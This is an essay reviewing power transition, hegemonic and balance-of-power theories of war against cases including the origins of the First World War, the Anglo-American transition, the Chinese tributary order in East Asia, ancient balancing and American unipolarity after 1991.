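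Relations eased as well. Britain and Germany worked together in 1912 and 1913 to keep the Balkan Wars from spreading. By June 1914 they had agreed terms on the Baghdad Railway, a German project in the Ottoman Empire that Britain had long opposed. A British naval squadron was visiting the German port of Kiel on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne.

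The war began with a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not one between Britain and Germany. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Germany, its ally, declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Britain was the last of Europe's five leading powers to go to war, on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium. Most of the British cabinet had opposed intervention until the previous weekend. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had offered not to annex any French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. His offer is hard to reconcile with the idea that Germany went to war to take Britain's place, at least in 1914.

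The political scientist John Vasquez used such evidence to revise the theory in a 1996 chapter, "When Are Power Transitions Dangerous?". He doubted that a transition leads to war by itself. In his account, wars between major powers usually grow out of territorial disputes, which governments make worse by forming alliances, building up arms and confronting each other in repeated crises. A shift in power matters if it contributes to this process. Austria-Hungary and Serbia had a territorial dispute over Bosnia, and France and Germany had one over Alsace-Lorraine. Britain and Germany had none, and would not have entered the same war without the alliances.

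Organski's followers can reasonably answer that German growth, though it may not have caused the Balkan crisis, made the outcome of a continental war matter to Britain. A weaker Germany could have fought France without threatening to dominate Europe. This explains why the war spread, as Houweling and Siccama also suggested. But it is a more modest claim than Organski's, and a balance-of-power theorist would agree with it.

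### The fear of Russia

German leaders were more worried about Russia, whose population was about two and a half times Germany's. After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its forces, and French loans helped pay for railways that would carry troops to the German border. Russia's Great Programme, a law of 1914, was to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised. Russia expected to be able to mobilise in about 18 days by 1917, which would have left the German plan with little chance of success.

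German records contain plenty of reasoning in favor of preventive war. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said of war "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had urged him to bring about a war before Russia finished rearming. In July Jagow wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers. Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded him as saying that Russia "grows and grows", though some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote his July entries after the war.

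Economic figures alone would not have justified such alarm. By Maddison's estimates, German output grew by about 2.8% a year from 1870 to 1913 and Russian output by about 2.4%. Russia grew faster only after 1900, by roughly 3.2% a year against 2.9%, and at that rate it would have gained less than 1% on Germany in the three years to 1917. In 1914 Russia had 14% of the world's population but only 8% of its iron and steel production and 4% of its energy use. The generals feared a military shift, which they expected by 1917. Fear of the longer term rested on a forecast that Russia would one day industrialise as thoroughly as Germany had, which is what Copeland means by potential power.

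Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, explain the alarm psychologically. They argue that leaders keep an old estimate of another country's strength until a shock such as a war forces them to revise it. They adjusted capability data for 1871–1914 to reflect this and compared the results with German diplomatic documents. German officials had dismissed Russia after its defeat in 1905, so its recovery seemed more sudden to them than it was. The adjusted scores matched the documents better than the raw scores, including on when Germany drew level with Britain. Tessman and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a preventive war against Russia better than an Anglo-German transition. Their method suits a theory about fear, but in a case this familiar, a model designed around known habits of perception has an advantage over raw data.

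Historians accept that the fear was real but disagree about what German leaders did because of it. Copeland argues that Bethmann wanted a major war by July 1914 and manoeuvred Russia into mobilising first, so that the German public would support the war and Britain might stay out. Others think Bethmann took a calculated risk, hoping that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia quickly while Russia stood aside, but prepared for a general war if Russia did not. There is evidence for both readings. When the Kaiser saw Serbia's conciliatory reply on 28 July, he thought it removed "every reason for war" and proposed that Austria-Hungary stop after occupying Belgrade. Bethmann delayed and weakened this proposal before passing it to Vienna, as Copeland would expect. But on the night of 29–30 July, after Britain had warned that it might intervene, he pressed Vienna to accept mediation. Copeland has to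 argue that Bethmann did this only so that later readers would think he had sought peace.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, agrees with Copeland that Germany provoked the war deliberately. But Copeland thinks Germany wanted only security, while Lieber argues from newly available evidence that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and knew that the war would probably be long and bloody. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, since a Germany that had beaten Russia for good would have dominated Europe anyway. Lieber also denies that the German army had a bold plan for quick victory. If he is right, this is a problem for Lee, who argues that the Schlieffen Plan, the scheme for a rapid campaign, shaped Germany's preventive motive. Without such a plan, German leaders would also have expected greater losses, which should have made a bargain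 more attractive.

Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across the capitals and objects to looking for the cause in Berlin. He gives more weight than most historians to Serbian involvement in the assassination, France's encouragement of Russia, and Russia's early decision to mobilise. Many German historians found this too lenient on Germany, which had promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support on 5 July. But Clark's account shows that the preventive explanation leaves out why Russia fought. A rising state should want to wait, and Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, when it was weaker.

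In 2017, Levy and the historian William Mulligan pointed out that theories of preventive war concentrate on the declining state and neglect how its target responds. Russia could have gained three more years of peace by letting Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, but its leaders feared that another retreat would destroy Russia's influence in the Balkans and make it a less valuable ally to France. A concession that preserved Russia's growth at home might have lost it the foreign support it was counting on, so waiting was less attractive than it looks from population and railway figures.

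### A good year for everyone

Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) found that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If only relative strength mattered, governments that agreed about the future could not all have held this view. Suppose both sides expected the chance of a German and Austrian victory to fall from 55% to 45% over three years. The chance of a French and Russian victory would then rise from 45% to 55%, so France and Russia should have preferred to wait.

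Snyder attributes the paradox to each government's worries about its allies and domestic politics. Austria-Hungary had firm German backing and might not have it next time. France could be confident that Russia would fight over a Balkan quarrel, but less confident that it would fight over one between France and Germany alone. A war in 1914 could therefore look better to both sides than a later one, because each feared that its coalition would weaken. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that all the continental powers planned to attack at once, in the mistaken belief that attack was the best defence.

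In Snyder and Levy's *Correspondence* (2015), Levy questioned the premise. Russia had the most obvious reason to prefer a later war, and a government in a crisis may think fighting is better than backing down even if it doesn't think the timing is good. That distinction seems right for Russia. It still leaves Germany with a strong preventive motive, Austria-Hungary with a more desperate one, and allies who were willing but not eager to fight. Even this weaker version is a problem for simple bargaining models, which treat each side as a single actor with one set of odds. Lebow's *What Can International Relations Theory Learn from the Origins of World War I?* (2014) goes further, arguing that recent historical work poses problems for balance-of-power theory, power transition theory and rationalist models. Leaders in 1914 exaggerated how constrained they were and how free everyone else was.

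### What a balance-of-power theorist would say

A balance-of-power theorist can explain the same events as a German bid for hegemony. Germany had the best army in Europe and the strongest economy on the continent. France and Russia allied in the 1890s, Britain moved towards them, and the coalition eventually defeated Germany with American help. The case supports claim (a), that other states resist a bid for dominance and usually defeat it.

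Claim (b), that equal power makes war less likely, fits this case poorly. The two coalitions were closely enough matched to fight for four years, yet neither deterred the other. A defender can say that British hesitation hid the true balance, and that Germany might have held back if Britain had committed itself early. This is possible, since Bethmann did waver when he heard the British warning. But Moltke had long expected to meet British troops in France and wanted war anyway. The coalition against Germany also helped produce the fear that led to the war, because German leaders saw France's loans for Russian railways as encirclement.

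Clark doubts that Britain was initially balancing against Germany. He argues that it made its agreements with France and Russia mainly to protect its empire from them. If so, British alignment is weaker evidence for both theories, because it did not begin as a response to German power. By 1914 Britain had both motives. British officials feared German control of the Channel coast, and some also worried about facing an angry, victorious Russia in Asia if Britain failed to help it.

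### Why Britain did not fight the United States

Holmes (2014) points out that Britain faced three rising powers at the turn of the century, Germany, Japan and the United States, and fought only Germany, with American help. By Maddison's estimates the American economy passed Britain's in the early 1870s, and other estimates put it ahead by 1860. In 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times the size of Britain's, while Germany's was only 5 or 6% larger than Britain's. If overtaking were enough to cause war, Britain should have been more likely to fight the United States than Germany.

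The transition from Britain to the United States was slow. The National Interest's *How Will We Know When China is Number One?* notes that scholars often date it from 1895 for convenience, but the United States passed the British Empire militarily only in the twentieth century, and London remained the world's financial centre until the 1920s.

The transition from British to American dominance was also less friendly than it looks in hindsight. In *Safe Passage*, Schake (2017) examines nine points of tension between 1823 and the Second World War, and thinks war was most likely in 1895, during a dispute between Britain and Venezuela over the border of British Guiana. President Grover Cleveland demanded arbitration, and his secretary of state declared that America's "fiat is law" on the continent. Britain rejected the demand. Schake recounts in Nelson's interview *Bow to the Hegemon* that Congress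 then backed Cleveland unanimously, although the American navy had only six ships in the Caribbean. More than 350 members of the British parliament signed an appeal for arbitration, which the government accepted within months.

Britain kept making concessions. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of a tribunal sided with the United States over Canada's border with Alaska. Britain then withdrew most of its warships from the western Atlantic. The peaceful outcome has at least four explanations, some of which would have been easier to use at the time than others.

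Organski's explanation is that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order, but in 1895 it did not behave like a satisfied state. It had high tariffs, claimed a special position in the Western Hemisphere and threatened war over a border far from its own. A researcher using that year's evidence might well have classified the United States as dissatisfied and Germany, which had not yet begun its bid for a world role, as safer.

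Schake emphasises that Britain and the United States came to see themselves as like each other and unlike everyone else, because Britain was becoming more democratic while the United States was acquiring an empire. She admits that this is impressionistic and that one case cannot support a firm conclusion. Contemporaries also disagreed about which countries were alike. In 1899 the British colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, publicly proposed an understanding between Britain, the United States and Germany, partly on grounds of race. The Kaiser was Queen Victoria's grandson, and Germany was one of Britain's best customers. The political scientist Ido Oren showed in 1995 that Woodrow Wilson, as a scholar, had admired Prussia's constitution and administration before Americans came to see Germany as an autocracy. People may have noticed the likeness between Britain and the United States more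 once the two countries had settled their quarrels.

Distance was easier to observe. The United States had a small army and an ocean between it and the British Isles, while the German fleet was a day's sailing away. War with the United States was also unattractive because Britain would have had to defend Canada along a border of thousands of miles. Balance-of-power theorists can use these facts to explain why Britain resisted Germany but gave way to the United States, the stronger challenger. In January 1896, during the Venezuelan dispute, the Kaiser sent a telegram congratulating the Boer leader Paul Kruger on repelling a British-backed raid. The British public turned its anger on Germany, and the government had another reason to settle its dispute with the United States.

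British concessions mattered, but by themselves they only describe how Britain and the United States avoided war. Their value depended on what the rising state wanted. The United States wanted Britain to stop competing for influence in the Americas, which Britain could do without endangering itself at home. In the naval talks of 1912, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war. If Britain had agreed and Germany had then defeated France and Russia, Britain would have faced a much stronger Germany alone. Both governments recognised this commitment problem.

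Of these explanations, a careful official could have assessed only distance and the content of the demands beforehand. Both made peace between Britain and the United States more likely, and assessing them does not require knowing whether a country was satisfied. The official would still have had much doubt in 1895, because no American promise could guarantee that the demands would stop at the Western Hemisphere.

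## The Chinese tributary order in East Asia

Organski, Gilpin and Copeland drew most of their cases from Europe, where no state stayed far ahead of the others for long. In East Asia, China had far more people and wealth than Korea, Vietnam or Japan throughout the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties. It stood at the top of a formal ranking of states that historians call the tributary order.

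Balance-of-power theorists should expect that China's neighbours armed and allied against it. Mearsheimer, however, thinks a state so much stronger than its neighbours will probably conquer them. Power transition and hegemonic theorists should expect peace as long as no challenger came close to China's power. The political scientist David Kang argues in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that there was a long peace, but that it rested on a ranking the neighbours accepted as well as on Chinese strength.

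### Investiture, tribute and rank

A new king of Korea or Vietnam asked the Chinese emperor for investiture, a ceremony that recognised him as his country's legitimate ruler and as the emperor's inferior. Recognition helped him against rivals at home. In return he sent tribute missions, which carried local goods to the Chinese capital, performed rituals of submission and came back with gifts. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes missions that could include hundreds of people and spent about six months in Beijing, trading news and books as well as goods.

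Higher-ranking countries could send tribute missions more often and trade more when they did. Korea sent several a year under the Ming. Vietnam, the highest-ranking country in Southeast Asia, sent 74 during the same dynasty, or one every 3.7 years. The Ming also tied legal foreign trade to tribute, so a ruler who wanted Chinese goods had a reason to submit. The Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" to reopen this trade, and later Japanese elites denounced him for it.

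Neighbours that submitted to China kept most of their independence in ordinary times. They had their own armies, laws and taxes, and could build smaller hierarchies themselves. Vietnam, for example, took tribute from Champa, a kingdom to its south that it was gradually conquering. The first Ming emperor, Hongwu, left his successors a list of fifteen countries "not to be invaded", which included Korea, Vietnam and Japan.

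### Two wars in nearly five centuries

Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. The first was the Ming occupation of Vietnam from 1407 to 1427. A Vietnamese minister, Hồ Quý Ly, had overthrown the Trần dynasty, and a member of the fallen royal family asked China for help. Vietnamese troops ambushed the small force the Ming sent to restore a Trần king. The emperor Yongle then sent 215,000 men and annexed the country. The rebel leader Lê Lợi eventually defeated the Ming army and immediately offered to resume tribute.

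The other was the Imjin War. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had just united Japan after a century of civil war, and in 1592 he invaded Korea with about 158,000 troops, intending to conquer China next. His army took Seoul within three weeks. The Korean navy then cut its supply lines, and Ming armies helped push it south. During a truce, the Ming tried to end the war by investing Hideyoshi as king of Japan. He wanted far more than a title, and attacked again in 1597. The Japanese withdrew after he died the next year.

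The Imjin War fits power transition theory badly, since Japan had only about a tenth of China's population and was not overtaking it. Japan's army was large, experienced and well supplied with firearms, so the two sides were closer in military power than in wealth. But Organski measured power by what a country could produce, and by that measure a weak state attacked a preponderant one.

A count of wars also hides how long they lasted. These two filled about 28 of the 473 years, or 6%.

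### What the chronicles record

Kang's book relied mainly on other historians' work, as Valerie Hansen, a historian of China, points out in *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System* (2011). It also used a list of about 800 conflicts from a Chinese military chronology. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, added a Korean chronology, which brought the total to over 1,100 entries. They concluded that relations among the states influenced by Chinese culture were unusually peaceful, and attributed this more to a shared belief in the ranking than to differences in power.

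The Vietnamese data are more detailed. Kang and his co-authors coded every violent incident from 1365 to 1789 in an official history that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859, noting who took part and whether the incident was a war, a border skirmish or an internal conflict. The history rarely gives casualties, so they could not use the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Instead, they judged from the text whether the fighting aimed at conquest or involved a major mobilisation.

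| Type of conflict | Incidents | Years in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| War between states | 69 | 39 |
| Border skirmish | 18 | 15 |
| Internal revolt | 100 | 56 |
| Contest over who should rule | 89 | 64 |
| Conflict not involving a Vietnamese dynasty | 3 | 3 |

Vietnam was at war with another state in 9% of the years by this count, though the article's introduction gives 27 years, or 7%. Kang and colleagues conclude that Vietnamese rulers worried much more about rebels and rival dynasties than about China, and they found little sign that Vietnam fortified its northern border or sought allies against China. Champa asked China for protection against Vietnam, which is the reverse of what balance theorists expect.

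These data are good evidence that domestic violence was the more common problem, but weaker evidence that China was not a threat. The Chinese state appears in the incidents 47 times, compared with 30 for Champa and 6 for Laos. Most of the Chinese entries come from one occupation, but a government can reasonably fear a neighbour that has annexed it once. The source may also understate war. The historian Paul Jakov Smith notes that the scholar-officials who wrote China's histories systematically played war down, and officials with a similar education compiled the Vietnamese one.

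### The steppe and the Manchus

China often fought on its other borders. Kang's figures, which Peter Turchin discusses in a review of the 2010 book, include more than 250 conflicts along the northern and western frontiers, mostly with steppe nomads. Kang attributes these conflicts to the lack of a common basis for a settlement, since the nomads did not share Confucian ideas about rank and government.

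In *Harmony and War*, Yuan-kang Wang explains the same wars in terms of power. He argues that Song (960–1279) and Ming leaders valued military force and assessed their enemies' strength shrewdly, whatever Confucian texts advised. Ming policy towards the Mongols broadly fits this argument. The Yongle emperor led five campaigns into the steppe while the dynasty was strong. After the Mongols captured a later emperor in 1449, the Ming turned to defence and built walls. But belief in Chinese superiority made war more likely in the late 1540s, when a weak Ming court planned to attack the Mongols partly because it thought it intolerable for "barbarians" to hold land that had once been Chinese.

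The Manchus are the most serious problem for Kang's argument. They came from the forests and plains northeast of China, and their founder, Nurhaci, had travelled to Beijing on tribute missions before he went to war with the Ming in 1618. His successors invaded Korea in 1627 and again in the winter of 1636–37, and took Beijing in 1644. As the Qing dynasty, they then headed the tributary order. They spent decades fighting the Zunghars, a Mongol people in what is now Xinjiang. Most of the roughly 600,000 Zunghars were killed, died of disease or fled during Qing campaigns in the 1750s.

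Hui (2023), in *'Getting Asia right'*, objects to how Kang classifies these wars. Kang treats the Manchus as nomads when they invade Korea and China, which keeps those wars out of his count of two, but as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang. He also leaves the Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788 off his list of major wars. Adding that expedition, the conquest of the Ming and the two invasions of Korea raises the total to six.

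A rough comparison with Europe shows how much the choice between Kang's count of wars and the wider count matters. European great powers fought each other about once a decade. If there were usually six of them, they made 15 pairs, which gives one war for every 150 pair-years. The four East Asian states made six pairs, but only four count, because Vietnam could hardly have fought Korea or Japan. Over 473 years, those four pairs had one war for every 946 pair-years on Kang's count, a sixth of the European rate, and one for every 315 on the wider count, about half the European rate. The lower rate would need a special explanation, but distance and the small number of states might account for the higher one.

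### How the neighbours used the ritual

Some historians doubt that there was a tributary system at all. John K. Fairbank, the American historian who popularised the idea, relied heavily on Chinese official records, which described almost every foreign visitor as a bearer of tribute, including Lord Macartney, the British envoy who came in 1793 to ask for better terms of trade. Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, argues that China had many separate relationships based on trade, force, diplomacy and ritual, and that its neighbours never accepted the Chinese view of their rank. Richard Smith (2013), in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System*, grants that Fairbank's followers generalised too much, but thinks Fairbank's critics have ignored valuable research on how tribute worked.

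Korean records suggest that Korea often used tributary ritual as a tactic. Ji-Young Lee, whose *China's Hegemony* (2016) draws on Korean letters and court documents, finds that Korean policy towards the early Ming alternated between compliance and defiance. In 1370 King Kongmin became a Ming tributary and sent an army into disputed territory despite a Ming warning. Feng Zhang's *Chinese Hegemony* (2015) adds that Korea formally adopted its policy of "serving the great" when it heard that Yongle had invaded Vietnam. King T'aejong told his officials to serve the Ming faithfully and strengthen the fortifications.

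Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors at home. Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* opens with the negotiation over status that produced the country's modern name. In 1802 the founder of the Nguyễn dynasty asked the Qing to recognise his country as Nam Việt. The Qing objected that an ancient kingdom of almost the same name had included two of China's southern provinces, and the two sides settled on Việt Nam.

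Kang has replies to most of this. He describes the order as formally unequal but informally equal, so a Vietnamese king was free under it to act as an emperor at home. He also argues that China could have attacked its neighbours but seldom did, and he challenges sceptics to find neighbours who were "placating China culturally while inwardly seething with resentment". Korea after 1637 comes close to fitting that description. The Manchus had forced it to send two princes as hostages, supply troops and stop building fortifications. Many Korean officials regarded the Qing as barbarians, and King Hyojong, who reigned from 1649 to 1659, trained musketeers for a war of revenge that he never dared to start.

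The tribute ritual could help keep the peace even if nobody believed in it. In 1388 Korea and the Ming nearly went to war over land in the north. The Korean commander, Yi Sŏng-gye, turned his army around, overthrew his government and submitted to the Ming, which let him keep the land. In Vietnam, Lê Lợi beat a Ming army and then asked to be a vassal, and Nguyễn Huệ, who drove out the Qing in 1789, sent apologies and tribute within months. In each case China received the higher rank and its neighbour kept the territory. Status is hard to divide when both sides want to be first, but the tributary order let them trade it for something else, such as territory.

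China often backed the tributary order with the threat of force. In 1540 the Ming assembled about 100,000 men on the Vietnamese border during a dispute over which of two dynasties was legitimate. One of the claimants, Mạc Đăng Dung, crossed the border bareheaded with forty officials, submitted, and gave up a little land. The Ming withdrew the army and recognised him, but at a lower rank than earlier Vietnamese rulers had held.

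### Power, culture, distance and limited aims

There are four main explanations for the peace that did exist. China may have been too strong to attack, the states may have shared a culture that ranked them, distance may have kept them apart, or China may have wanted little that it did not already have. These explanations are hard to separate because Korea, Vietnam and Japan were all weaker than China, influenced by Confucianism and difficult to conquer. In a 2017 debate on Kang's work in the Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies (HJAS), Hendrik Spruyt argued that Kang's research design therefore cannot show that culture was the main cause of the peace. He called for comparisons across more regions and periods. Kang and his co-authors also did not test whether hierarchy causes peace, because Vietnam and China were in a hierarchy throughout the study period.

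China's defeat in 1449 allows a rough test of whether its power alone kept Vietnam obedient. If it did, Vietnam should have become less obedient afterward, but it sent nine missions in the 14 years up to the defeat and nine in the 15 years after it. Habit, trade or the value of recognition must also have had some influence, though China was still many times larger.

Korea's relations with the Qing offer a test of whether shared culture kept the peace, because Korean respect for China's rulers collapsed while those rulers remained powerful. Peace still lasted for more than two centuries. Shared culture also did not prevent war between near-equals. The Trịnh and Nguyễn families, who ruled northern and southern Vietnam as effectively separate states, fought repeatedly from 1627 to 1672. Scholars who count such wars as internal will tend to find that Confucian states lived in peace.

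Distance best explains the long peace between China and Japan. Japan stopped sending tribute in the mid-sixteenth century and never resumed, yet after the Imjin War ended in 1598 it did not fight China again until 1894. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset covering 1598 to 1894 and describes relations in the region as often tenuous and based more on shared interests than on communal spirit. But distance does not explain why the Qing left Korea unconquered, since they conquered the Zunghars, whose heartland was about three times as far from Beijing as Seoul was.

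The remaining explanation is that Korea and Vietnam were not worth conquering. Hui argues in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* that each dynasty learned this from failed campaigns, which could empty the treasury and drive peasants to revolt. Saeyoung Park, another contributor to the 2017 debate, thinks tribute gave China little power abroad and mainly brought domestic legitimacy, which an emperor could have without governing the tributary states. Song Nianshen describes a similar argument by Zhou Fangyin, who treats tribute as a rational political arrangement rather than a cultural one. In the comparison Organski's followers use, China had a good chance of winning a war but little to gain from one. The Zunghars were different because they competed with the Qing for control of the Mongols and Tibet, so destroying them removed a rival.

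Limited aims and the cost of conquest fit more of these cases than any other single explanation. Chinese preponderance helps to explain why Korea did not attack, and shared culture made disputes easier to settle. An earlier case suggests that peace required neither. In 1005 the Song made a treaty with the Khitan Liao, a steppe empire about as strong as itself. The two rulers addressed each other as emperors, the Song paid the Liao in silver and silk every year, and the peace lasted more than a century. Balance-of-power theorists can cite it as evidence for their theory because the two sides were roughly equal.

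### Power transition theory seen from East Asia

In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang use 1,500 years of East Asian history to argue that power transition theory generalises from Europe. They find that internal challenges caused almost every change of regime before the twentieth century, and that the few exceptions did not follow the theory's pattern. They attribute the region's stability to a "common conjecture", a shared understanding of who should lead and where everyone else ranked. Because this understanding survived wars and the fall of dynasties, states could return to their old relationships. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Kang argued that a scholar who began with Asia would not have devised power transition theory. He and Ma also draw lessons from this history for current US-China relations.

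The fall of the Ming shows the strength of their argument. The Manchus had a tiny fraction of China's population and never came near parity with it in wealth. Chinese rebels, not Manchus, captured Beijing first in 1644, and a Ming general then let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight them. An observer looking for a challenger whose output was approaching the leader's would not have foreseen the conquest. Organski's followers could reply that their formula includes political capacity, which had collapsed under the last Ming emperors. But political capacity in the seventeenth century would be very difficult to measure, and the Ming's would have to be low enough to cancel China's enormous advantage in population.

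Their criticism applies less to Organski than to Gilpin. Organski limited his theory to the industrial age, so evidence from before 1800 cannot refute it. Gilpin claimed to describe international politics since ancient Greece, so the East Asian record is a fair test of his theory and of Allison's Thucydides Trap. China had no challenger for long stretches of that record. Those periods support the idea that a dominant power can keep the peace with its weaker neighbours, but they cannot show what happens when one of them catches up.

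Ma and Kang's count also separates internal and external causes too sharply. The Sui dynasty fell to rebellion in 618 after repeated, ruinous attempts to conquer the Korean kingdom of Koguryŏ. The late Ming raised taxes to pay for its war against the Manchus, which added to the unrest that destroyed the dynasty. Foreign wars helped cause both collapses, though historians can reasonably list them as internal.

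## Do other states resist a single dominant power?

China's neighbours never formed a lasting coalition against it, which counts against claim (a), that other states resist a bid for dominance and usually defeat it. The evidence for this comes mainly from modern Europe. Researchers have since tested the claim more systematically in Europe and extended the tests to the seas and the ancient world. They have argued most about the United States after 1991, because many balance theorists expected other great powers to combine against it and hegemonic theorists did not.

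### Armies and fleets

Levy and Thompson tested the claim on the European great powers since 1495. They identified the leading land power, measured its share of the great powers' military strength, and checked whether the others allied against it. The others tended to do so when that share was about a third or more, but showed no clear tendency below that level. This supports claim (a) in a narrower form, since a state could be the strongest in Europe without provoking a coalition.

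Forming a coalition is also easier than winning with one. France fought seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 and beat the first five. In 1812 Prussia and Austria sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia. They changed sides only after the invasion had destroyed most of his army, so his own overreach contributed a lot to his defeat.

In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) then asked whether states ally against the leading sea power, and found the opposite pattern over the same five centuries. When sea power was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

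An army can occupy a country and depose its government, which a fleet can hardly do alone. Levy and Thompson argue that maritime powers mostly want markets, and that other great powers may resent their terms of trade but fear invasion much more. A continental state can also gain from siding with the maritime leader, through trade or through help against a dangerous neighbour. On this view, it is unsurprising that no coalition has formed against the United States.

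The argument fits nineteenth-century Britain well, since Britain had a small army, but it fits the United States less well, since the United States has stationed large forces in Europe and Asia since 1945 and overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. Many American alliances also began as protection against the Soviet Union, so they do not show how great powers treat a maritime leader when no land power threatens them.

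### Conquest in the ancient world

The widest test of balancing comes from Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) and a companion article with six co-authors. The article presented eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years, including the Assyrian Near East, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas before and after European conquest. The researchers asked whether states combined against the strongest and whether power ended up balanced. They found no general tendency towards balance, and power was lopsided about as often as it was balanced in the systems they surveyed.

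China's Warring States period shows how balancing can fail. Five states attacked a rising Qin in 318 BC and lost. Later coalitions had only brief success, partly because Qin bribed its rivals' officials and offered their governments separate deals. Qin conquered the last six states one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

In the Mediterranean, the Greek states acted much as balance theorists would advise, but they balanced against the nearer danger rather than Rome, the power that came to dominate them. Around 200 BC, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Macedon and its ally, the Seleucid king Antiochus III. Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BC and Antiochus a few years later. By 168 BC no state in the region could match Rome.

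Wohlforth and his co-authors found that other factors explained the limits of empire better than balance-of-power theory did. A conqueror that could not tax and govern new territory gained little strength from it. New powers also entered from the edges of a system and restored the balance. Europe's history can be read the same way, because the United States, an ocean away, helped to defeat Germany in both world wars.

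These cases seriously weaken the idea that anarchy naturally produces balance. Nexon thinks a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might survive, in which states often balance but the system need not end up balanced. The ancient record only partly supports hegemonic theorists. Dominance was common, as they claim, but Qin's empire collapsed in rebellion about fifteen years after unification, and Assyria kept its position by campaigning almost constantly.

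### A lead too large to balance

In 1999 most scholars who discussed American dominance expected it to be brief. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would last and keep the peace. He described the system as unipolar, meaning that it had only one great power of the first rank, because one of the two that existed in 1990 had since gone.

Wohlforth reasoned that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would compete with it for leadership. Most states would lose so much by opposing it that they would do better to side with it. He also argued that the United States had the means and motive to run alliances that calmed local rivalries. The outcome of a quarrel would hardly be in doubt once the United States took sides.

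A hypothetical system of four great powers shows why a larger lead for the strongest state may reduce resistance to it. In this example, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

| Leader's share | Shares of the other three | All three together | If any one stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25%, 20%, 20% | 65% | 40–45%, still ahead |
| 45% | 20%, 20%, 15% | 55% | 35–40%, behind |
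| 55% | 15%, 15%, 15% | 45% | 30%, far behind |

If the leader has 35% of total power, the others can outweigh it even if one of them stays out. At 45% they need everybody, and each has to worry that another will make a separate deal. At 55% all of them together are weaker than the leader. Resistance should therefore be strongest when the leader is threatening but can still be beaten.

This would fit Levy and Thompson's threshold of about a third, and also the absence of a coalition against the United States after 1991. The United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending around 2010, and many of the other big spenders were its allies. But America's position as a sea power would also explain the absence, as would nuclear weapons, which let Russia and China protect themselves without a coalition, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

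The claim in Wohlforth's title also depends on what "stability" means. It can mean that an order lasts, that the great powers do not fight each other, or that there is little war of any kind. Waltz included both duration and peace in his definition in 1964, dropped peace in 1979 and later called the earlier usage a mistake. Wohlforth went back to the 1964 definition. Since 1991, the record of peace between great powers has been good, but the amount of war is disputed and the order's duration is increasingly in doubt.

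### Peace between the great powers

The United States has not fought Russia or China since the Cold War ended, as Wohlforth expected. The absence of great-power war is partly a matter of definition, because a system with one great power cannot have a war between great powers. The next most powerful states have not fought each other either, which is more informative. The exception among nuclear powers is India and Pakistan, which fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and clashed again in 2025.

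American preponderance may explain only part of the peace between great powers. They had already avoided war with each other for 36 years when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Levy describes a much longer decline in the frequency of great-power war, and a shift in warfare towards weaker states and civil wars. The wars that great powers did fight became more destructive over the same centuries, so we can infer little from a long peace about how bad the next war would be.

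### The leading power's own wars

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepts that unipolarity prevents war between great powers but argues that it encourages other wars. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which can deter even the leading state, and minor powers, which cannot. Nuclear-armed states count as major powers, so that category includes North Korea as well as China.

A weak state that quarrels with a great power may find protection from another great power, but in a unipolar system there is no other. Most weak states therefore give way. Some do not, because they have a rival that the leading power supports or because they find the existing situation intolerable. Such a state tries to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The leading power wants to stop it before it succeeds, and may start a preventive war. War can also begin when a weak state makes a small territorial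 gain and misjudges whether the leading power will tolerate it.

The Gulf War fits this account well. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, expecting the United States to accept the invasion, and an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out in early 1991. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained afterwards, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia hoped for Russian help during NATO's bombing in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to settle. When American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, neither Russia nor China intervened militarily.

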